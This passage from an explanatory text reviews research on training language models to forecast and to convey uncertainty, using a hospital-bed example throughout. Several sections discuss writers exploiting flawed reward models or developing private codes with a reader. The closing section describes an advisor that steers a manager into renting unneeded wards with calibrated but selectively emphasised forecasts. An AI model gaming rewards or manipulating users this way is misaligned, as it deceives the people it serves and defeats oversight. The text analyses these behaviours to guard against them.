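| 105 | +4.6 | −5.4 | +2.1 | −325 |
| 140 | −4.2 | +20.8 | +2.1 | −1,200 |

Under squared error, 140 is by far the worst of the three samples. Under the new method, it gets the same reward as 105 because it is the only sample that covers the bad winter. With these three samples, 140 has a positive average reward whenever the chance of a bad winter is above one in six.

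Park and colleagues used the method to train Qwen3-4B, a small model, to predict how long programs run, how much memory they use, and properties of molecules such as solubility. They then applied the same width adjustment to the intervals from every method they compared. On average across five datasets, the share of outcomes inside this method's 90% intervals differed from 90% by 3 percentage points. The difference was 15 points after ordinary fine-tuning on examples and 42 after training with squared error.

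The averages of the samples also became more accurate. For running times, their rank correlation with the true values was 0.66, compared with 0.61 for fine-tuning and 0.60 for squared error. Adding a variety bonus to the squared-error reward didn't raise the correlation (0.59 at best), so more spread alone doesn't explain the improvement.

None of these tasks involves predicting future events, and the results for 90% intervals say little about the extreme tail.

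### Training the probabilities a model writes

The same kind of reward can apply to written probabilities. *GPU Forecasters* (Khan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B to predict how much faster one program for a graphics chip would run than another. The model wrote a probability for each of eight ranges of speed-up. Its calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and how often it was right, was 0.44 before training.

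Rewarding the model only for choosing the right range lowered this error by 0.03. Adding CRPS to the reward lowered it by the same amount, while adding the Brier score lowered it by 0.11. After each of the three kinds of training, the predicted speed-ups were further from the true ones than before.

The weak result for CRPS may come from its scale. In this version, a model that puts all its probability on the range next to the right one loses one-seventh of a point under CRPS and a full point under the Brier score. The calibration measure also uses only the range the model rates most likely, so it gives little evidence of whether the rest of the distribution improved.

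*ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air to forecast real events. The model searched dated news articles and gave probabilities at several dates before each result, and its reward in training was based on the Brier score, where lower is better. On new questions, training reduced its average score from 0.731 to 0.626. The untrained model was only slightly better than giving every outcome the same probability, which scores 0.771. On a second set of questions, training reduced the model's score from 0.612 to 0.528. The model became better both at finding evidence and at turning it into probabilities.

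Ye and colleagues also found that a common training shortcut can spoil a proper scoring rule. The training method, GRPO, generates several forecasts for the same question and compares each one's reward with the group's average. The usual version then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Ye and colleagues prove that, for large groups, this makes training aim for probabilities proportional to

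(true probability of an outcome) / (standard deviation of the scores when that outcome happens).

Suppose the true chance of a new strain is 25%, and the model's forecasts vary slightly around that figure. Their Brier scores vary three times as much when the strain arrives as when it doesn't, so the formula gives a target of 10% instead of 25%. Once the forecasts fall to 10%, the target is below 4%.

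Ye and colleagues left out the division. In their experiments, including it made the probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the outcome given the highest probability was correct, so a developer who checked only that accuracy would miss the problem.

### Training a model to draw at random

Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, tried to train models to sample more accurately. They cite recent work in which frontier models could turn random numbers from the prompt into draws from a stated distribution, but failed to draw from it directly. Their training prompts asked for one random number from a named distribution, such as a bell curve with a given mean.

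One version of the training calculates the right probability for each piece of the number. If a model wrote the hospital's peak one digit at a time, the first digit should be 1 about 63% of the time. After a 1, the next digit should be 5 about 6% of the time, which covers peaks from 150 to 159. The other version draws many numbers from the distribution and uses them as ordinary training examples. It worked about as well but took roughly ten times as many training steps.

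Across 12 models, both versions typically cut the sampling error by a factor of two to four. The improvement held for 12 kinds of distribution the models had not trained on, including blends of two bell curves like the hospital's. The trained models also gave more varied answers to requests such as "tell me a random city", but some got worse at arithmetic.

An ordinary program can draw 10,000 simulated bed counts from a written distribution, so the hospital doesn't need such a model for that. The training may help more with outcomes that nobody can list in advance, such as the different ways a bad winter could unfold. Without it, a model that tends towards one answer might describe a new flu strain every time and never a burst pipe at the neighbouring hospital.

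## How could an assistant be trained to convey a distribution well?

Most of the training described so far grades the samples or probabilities that a model produces. A model could score perfectly on it and still write a message that leaves the hospital's manager thinking a peak above 150 beds can't happen. To improve the message, developers need a reward that depends on what a reader believes after reading it.

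### Grading the reader's forecast

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, proposed such a reward. A language model writes a text *z*. A reader who relies only on that text then receives a related question *x* and gives a probability to each possible answer. This forecast is f(x, z). The model is linguistically calibrated for that reader if

P(the answer is y | f(x, z) = p) = p(y) for every forecast p and every answer y.

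An advisor is linguistically calibrated for a group of managers if, when its messages lead them to conclude that a shortage has a 10% chance, the shortage happens in 10% of those cases. The advisor can use percentages, hedges or a list of alternatives, as long as readers end up with calibrated probabilities. Mielke and colleagues introduced the term in 2022 for single claims. A long text makes many claims and has no single confidence level to check, so Band and colleagues check the reader's answers.

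The reward is the natural logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the true answer. It is −0.51 if the reader gave that answer 60%, and −2.30 if the reader gave it 10%. This reward is a proper scoring rule, and it stands in for the reader's real gains and losses, which developers can rarely observe.

### Eight drafts and a stand-in reader

Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model, using trivia questions. They first had to teach it to express confidence. They turned each question into a request for a paragraph, and the model wrote eight drafts. Claude 2 condensed these into one paragraph, with confidence statements that reflected how many drafts made each claim. The researchers then trained Llama on 10,000 of these summaries to write such summaries without the drafts.

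The second stage was reinforcement learning with the log reward. Using Claude as the reader at every step would have cost too much, so the researchers trained two smaller models to imitate it. One listed every answer in the paragraph, and the other gave each answer a probability. These probabilities did not have to add up to 100%, so the writer could have exploited the reward by making every answer look likely. To discourage this, the reward included a penalty for totals other than 100%. Another penalty kept the writer close to its first-stage version, which limited how far it could exploit flaws in the two smaller models.

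The table compares the result with a version of Llama trained only to be correct. The calibration error is based on the reader's confidence in the top answer.

| Test | Reader | Accuracy: trained to be correct | Accuracy: linguistic calibration | Calibration error: trained to be correct | Calibration error: linguistic calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | Claude | 63% | 65% | 0.37 | 0.11 |
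| Trivia | people | 60% | 60% | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Science exams | Claude | 56% | 57% | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Biomedicine | Claude | 38% | 39% | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Biographies, claim by claim | Claude | 40% | 47% | 0.60 | 0.27 |

The training used only trivia, so the lower three rows show that the skill carried over to new subjects, though the 34-point gap in biomedicine is still large. The comparison model seldom expressed doubt, so in the tests with Claude the researchers counted its confidence as 100%, which made its calibration error equal to its share of wrong answers. Much of the improvement thus comes from stating any confidence at all. The second stage alone reduced the error on trivia from 0.17 to 0.11 with Claude as the reader, and from 0.16 to 0.12 with human readers.

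The test with people was also easier than real reading. The workers saw the correct answer next to each paragraph because they had to record the paragraph's top answer, its confidence and whether it was right. Band and colleagues told them to read literally. The researchers started with 117 workers, kept the 15 who did best on two qualifying tests, and later dropped five whose answers no longer agreed well with Claude's. Even then, the correlation between people's and Claude's confidence readings was only 0.63 for the fully trained model, compared with 0.89 between two people in a small sample.

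A bigger limitation for the hospital is that the writer could practically tell the question from the request. One request was for a paragraph about a famous novel whose young hero hides in an apple barrel at sea, and the question was which novel that is. The experiment therefore shows that training can teach a model to convey its confidence in an answer, but it doesn't test whether this works for questions the model doesn't anticipate.

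### Successors

*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) replaces the reader's forecast with a simpler decision, in which a simulated listener accepts or rejects each answer according to how confident it sounds. Training favours right answers that the listener accepts and wrong ones that it rejects, and treats accepting a wrong answer as the worst result. Five people then judged answers they didn't already know. Of 79 answers from the untrained model, they accepted 31 right ones and 32 wrong ones. Of 78 from the trained model, they accepted 30 right ones and 17 wrong ones. In an automated test, the share of questions the model didn't answer rose from 1% before training to 25% after.

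Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, dropped the reader and had the model state its own confidence *q*. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of *q*. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model reports this honestly, the average reward is

p − p(1 − p) = p²,

so the model does best by giving its most likely answer with its true confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why a log score would be dangerous here. A model that is 50% sure would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average for an honest answer, but 0 for an absurd answer with zero confidence. This loophole doesn't exist in the reward from Band and colleagues, because an absurd text leads the reader to give the truth almost no probability.

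Other researchers work on individual statements and phrases. *LoVeC* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to attach a confidence score to each statement in a long answer. The training doesn't penalise the model for a false statement as long as the model gives it a low score. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) picks hedging phrases from a dictionary to match a corrected probability distribution, instead of leaving the choice to the model.

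*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) describes a system that expresses doubt by making less specific claims. The system samples 100 answers to a question and groups them by meaning. It starts with the most common group and adds similar groups until the set covers a chosen share of the samples. A language model then writes a claim that fits the whole set. The researchers used half of their questions to find how large that share must be for a required proportion of claims to be true. On the other half, accuracy was close to the guaranteed minimum.

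They also trained a model to rewrite claims this way. As the required confidence rose, the model changed "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994" to a claim about the year 1994, and then to a claim that his birthday is not a common one, which tells the reader very little. For the hospital, this method amounts to replacing "104 beds" with a wide enough range, and the manager would still have to guess how likely each number in that range is.

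### Drawing the questions after the message

All of these methods deal with claims that are either true or false. The proposal below adapts the reward from Band and colleagues to whole distributions. It is not an established method.

1. The developer supplies a forecast distribution as a joint sample, such as 10,000 simulated winters.
2. The model studies the sample and writes a message, without knowing what the reader will ask.
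3. A program then draws questions at random. Some concern tails ("above 163 beds?"), some ranges ("between 110 and 130?") and some conditions ("above 150 if a new strain arrives?").
4. A simulated reader, a language model that sees only the message and the questions, gives a probability for each.
5. The program finds the right probability *p* in the sample and compares it with the reader's answer *r*.

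The reward for each question is

p ln(r) + (1 − p) ln(1 − r),

which is highest when *r* equals *p*. For questions that ask for a number of beds, the program can charge the reader 19 units for each missing bed and 1 for each spare one, so that the best answer is the 95% quantile.

The sample supplies the answers, so training doesn't have to wait for the winter to end. Xu et al. (2026) point out in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey of the field, that rewards from real events are sparse and delayed. Developers could also invent any number of distributions, including ones with two humps or long tails. With invented cases, the reader can't rely on what it already knows about flu. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that their listener had trouble ignoring its own knowledge even when told to, so they had to delete the answers from the texts it judged.

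This training would teach a model to convey a forecast, but not to make a better one. The developer would train forecasting separately on real outcomes, as Ye and colleagues do, and could then tell whether a bad decision came from the forecast or from how the model conveyed it.

A model could also learn which questions are used in training instead of learning the general skill. If a third of the questions concerned 150 beds, every message would mention 150 beds. Random thresholds make this harder, but the developer should also keep some kinds of question out of training. The model might train on questions about tails, ranges and the flu, and then be tested on questions about two hospitals running short together, or about beds and nurses in the same week. If scores rise only on the familiar kinds, the model hasn't learned the general skill. The developer should also compare the model's messages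 with a fixed template, such as the layered answer in the chapter on conversation, because training isn't worth the trouble if it can't beat a template.

### Why tail questions barely count

The log reward penalizes a model only slightly when its message leads a hospital to underestimate the chance of a very high peak. Suppose a message gives only the mean and standard deviation, so the reader assumes a bell curve and puts the chance of a peak above 150 beds at 3.3%, when the true figure is 7.7%. The reader's expected log loss (the reward with its sign reversed) is 0.294, compared with 0.271 for a reader who knows the true figure. The model's expected reward therefore falls by only about 0.02, even though the reader underestimates the risk by more than half.

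The table gives this extra loss for several mistakes. It treats an answer of 0% as 0.01%, the same floor Band and colleagues used, because the log of zero would make the loss infinite.

| Question | What the message contained | Reader's answer | Right answer | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 150 if a new strain arrives? | all about beds, nothing about the flu | 7.7% | 31% | 0.23 |
| Above 160? | one range, which the reader takes as the limits | 0% | 4% | 0.20 |
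| Above 121? | one range | 50% | 22% | 0.17 |
| Above 150? | mean and standard deviation | 3.3% | 7.7% | 0.02 |
| Above 180? | mean and standard deviation | 0.07% | 0.57% | 0.007 |

The reward therefore strongly discourages messages that make a reader rule out a bad winter, but hardly discourages messages that make a bad winter seem several times less likely than it is. The Brier score would be even worse, because it penalizes the mistake about 121 beds 40 times as much as the mistake about 150, while the log score penalizes it about seven times as much.

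The simplest remedy is to ask about tails more often or give those questions more weight. The error about 180 beds would need more than 20 times the weight of the one about 121 to count as much. Neither change distorts the reader's best answer, because the true answer still earns the most reward on each question.

However, the weight must depend on the question and never on the outcome. If a developer trained on real winters and counted each one above 150 beds ten times, the best-scoring answer to "above 150?" would rise from 7.7% to about 45%.

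The program can also use conditional questions about the tail, which magnify errors. One example is "If 157 beds are not enough, how likely is it that the hospital needs more than 180?" The right answer is about 12%, but the bell curve implies about 4%. The extra loss from answering 4% is about 0.05, several times as much as for the direct question about 180 beds.

### A reader that is too good at statistics

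In January, a manager may need to work out the chance of a new strain from three percentages. A capable language model will get the right answer, 93%, from almost any message that contains them. Most people won't, and many will do better if the message gives counts. If a developer uses the capable model as the reader in training, percentages and counts will appear to work equally well, and the assistant might learn to give percentages.

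Telling the model to read like an ordinary person doesn't fix this. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, compared language models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils on a reading test. They told the models to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old would, and that such a pupil may not always be right. The pupils in the main comparison group averaged 69%, while the six models scored 96% to 99%. The newer Gemini model scored higher than the older, cheaper one, so better models may make worse stand-ins for ordinary readers. Random guessing matched the spread of pupils' scores more closely than any of the models.

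Simulated readers may also make the wrong kinds of mistake. Panda (2026), in *LLM-Based Visualization Evaluation*, argues that a model playing someone who reads charts badly tends to make errors that are too coherent, partly because people who can't read a chart seldom write about it. Panda expects models to be better at predicting which tasks are harder for weak readers than at predicting how much harder they are. Training requires predicting how much harder too, since it involves weighing a clearer explanation of the flu against, say, an extra threshold.

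One remedy is to limit what the simulated reader can use. Balog and Bakken let their model keep only a certain number of statements from the text and answer from those alone, which brought its scores significantly closer to the pupils'. According to research they cite, adults can hold only about four separate items in mind, so a simulated manager might keep four facts from the advisor's message. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports that models without chat training make many typical human errors, though usually less often than people do. It suggests that a second model could estimate how likely a person with a given background is to know something, and the simulated person could then use that knowledge with the same probability.

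The developer could also give the simulated readers mistakes that experiments have measured. Some would treat a 90% interval as the full range of possible values, and others would confuse the chance that the strain and a busy winter both occur with the chance of the strain given a busy winter. For the January question, the second mistake turns 93% into 21% and raises the expected loss from about 0.27 to 1.46. Training with these readers would therefore strongly favor a message that prevents it.

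Rewarding the reader's answers seems safer than rewarding simulated decisions. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that reasoning models maximise expected gains unless told otherwise, whereas almost nobody in the road-salt experiment reported weighing the costs. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that models' choices under risk stay close to the options most likely to succeed, so those choices are a poor guide to how a manager will treat a rare disaster.

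To check the simulated reader, researchers can give people pairs of messages about the same forecast and ask them the questions from the bank. The simulated reader needs to pick the same message as the better one, even if it makes fewer mistakes than people do. Researchers should check this separately for tails, ranges and conditions, because good agreement on easy questions could hide a failure on conditional ones. The people should also resemble the advisor's users. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in four countries and found that the simulation worked worst for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

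### Words that only the models understand

If the writer and the reader train together, they can develop a private code. For example, the writer might use "conceivable" whenever the chance is between 5% and 10%, and the reader might learn to decode it perfectly. Their scores would rise, but a manager wouldn't know what the word meant. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues note that researchers who study communication games between models call this semantic drift.

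Band and colleagues reduced the risk by training the stand-in reader first and keeping it fixed while they trained the writer. But the part of the reader that assigned probabilities started from the same model as the writer, so the two may have shared some tendencies from the start. A reader built on another company's model would be a better test.

Even with a fixed reader, a writer can learn an odd style. When asked which month Pearl Harbor was attacked, the model trained by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues answered December with 100% confidence and gave the rationale "Pearl Harbor. Duh." The tone signals certainty, but a hospital manager may dislike it.

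Ordinary hedges are also easy to misunderstand. *"Very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) averages human readings from several earlier studies and puts "very unlikely" at about 12%, "unlikely" at 20% and "quite unlikely" at 25%, so a writer that used "quite unlikely" as a stronger form of "unlikely" would mislead people slightly. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* cites experiments in which people took the same expression to mean a higher chance when the event was more common or its consequences more severe. A manager may therefore read "unlikely" differently for a shortage of intensive-care beds and for a late delivery to the canteen, and no fixed table of words and numbers will correct for that. Requiring a number for every probability that matters prevents most of these misunderstandings.

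During training, the developer can check for remaining drift by regularly showing people messages from earlier and later versions of the assistant and asking them for probabilities. If the simulated reader's score keeps rising while people's scores stay flat, the later improvement comes from something that only the models can use.

### Long messages and confident ones

A model trained with a simulated reader may learn to list 40 thresholds, because a simulated reader doesn't get tired. *Enhancing Patient-Centric Communication* (2025) asked people and a language model how hard hospital discharge summaries were to understand. For one long summary, 30% of people answered "somewhat difficult" or "extremely difficult", while the language model predicted that nobody would.

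The developer could subtract a penalty from the writer's score for each word. Suppose the penalty is 0.001 per word and a tenth of the questions ask about a peak above 150 beds if a new strain arrives. The sentence "If a new strain arrives, the chance of more than 150 beds is 31%" has 14 words, so its penalty is 0.014. For a reader who would otherwise answer 7.7%, it raises the average score by 0.023, so the writer should include it. But "The chance of more than 180 beds is 0.57%" has a penalty of 0.009 and raises the average score by only 0.0007, even if another tenth of the questions ask about 180 beds. A length penalty therefore makes the extreme tail one of the first things the writer omits, unless the program also gives tail questions more weight.

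Researchers can't calculate the right penalty for each word, because it depends on how people read. They could instead randomly assign managers to shorter and longer versions of the same message, let them read at their own pace and question them a week later. If the longer version leads to worse answers about the flu, the extra thresholds did more harm than good.

Developers often train chatbots on people's choices between two answers, which can also harm calibration because people may choose the more confident answer. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues cite earlier research which found that models trained on human feedback were worse calibrated than the models they started from, and blamed feedback data that penalises hedging. Damani and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning for correct answers also harms calibration.

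Replacing the raters with simulated ones wouldn't help. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found that the simulated users were too cooperative and gave uniformly more positive feedback.

In the proposed training, the reward depends only on the reader's answers, so a preference for confident messages can't affect it. That preference can still undo the result if the developer later trains on ratings, so the developer should repeat the reader test after every later stage of training. Researchers can also ask people which of two messages they prefer, then test what the same people learned from each. If people prefer the message that leads to worse answers, the developer can still use their ratings to adjust tone, but not to decide how much uncertainty to mention.

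### Steering with calibrated forecasts

An advisor supplied by a company that rents out temporary wards might persuade the hospital to rent more than it needs without ever stating a false probability.

In *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration*, Tang, Fang and colleagues (2025) study this kind of influence. A sender makes predictions and cares about what the receivers do, while the receivers act as if the predictions were true. The predictions must be decision calibrated, meaning right on average within each group of cases where a receiver takes the same action. Tang and colleagues give an algorithm that learns from past data which predictions serve the sender best under this rule. Their examples are fairly benign, such as a government issuing forecasts to encourage farmers to grow a wider range of crops.

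The hospital's temporary ward from the chapter on charts is an example of this. The ward costs 10 units and is worth opening when the chance of a peak above 150 beds is more than 10%. The advisor learns each October whether the new strain has arrived. An honest advisor says 31% in the quarter of winters with the strain and practically 0% in the rest. The ward company's advisor says 10.3% in every winter with the strain and in two-thirds of the others, or three winters out of four overall. That figure is perfectly calibrated, because the peak does exceed 150 beds in 10.3% of those winters.

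| Advisor | Winters in which the manager opens the ward | Average cost per winter | Average log loss on "above 150?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 25% | 2.5 | 0.15 |
| Ward company's | 75% | 7.5 | 0.25 |
| None, only the long-run 7.7% | 0% | 7.7 | 0.27 |

The company's advisor triples the use of the ward and leaves the manager barely better off than with no forecast. Given the messages, the manager still has no reason to regret following the advice. A developer who checked only calibration would find both advisors perfect. The log reward distinguishes them because it also penalises withholding information. That is a good reason to train on the full score and use calibration only as an additional check.

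An advisor can also steer a decision by choosing which true statements to stress. "With a new strain, there is a 31% chance that you will need more than 150 beds" makes the ward sound necessary, while "150 beds are enough in 12 winters out of 13" makes it sound wasteful. A perfect reader that gets both sentences will give the same answers whichever comes first, but busy managers may remember only the one they read first. Training with a perfect reader therefore can't discourage this kind of steering. Training with a forgetful reader can, but only if it forgets the same things people do.

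The reward also can't remove an aim that comes from somewhere else. If the company adds a bonus for each ward it rents, the model may learn to trade a slightly lower clarity score for the bonus. Auditors who have access to both the advisor's messages and its stored forecast can compare them to look for this.

An experiment with people could measure the effect directly. Researchers would give the same stored forecast to several versions of the advisor, each instructed to serve either the ward company, the finance office or the manager. Each version would write a message, and managers would receive one at random, answer questions about the forecast and decide whether to open the ward. If the managers' answers differ between versions, the messages have changed what they believe about the winter. If only the decisions differ, the emphasis has changed how much weight they give to the same risk.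 Researchers would have to record decisions as well as answers, because a reward based only on answers would miss this second effect.
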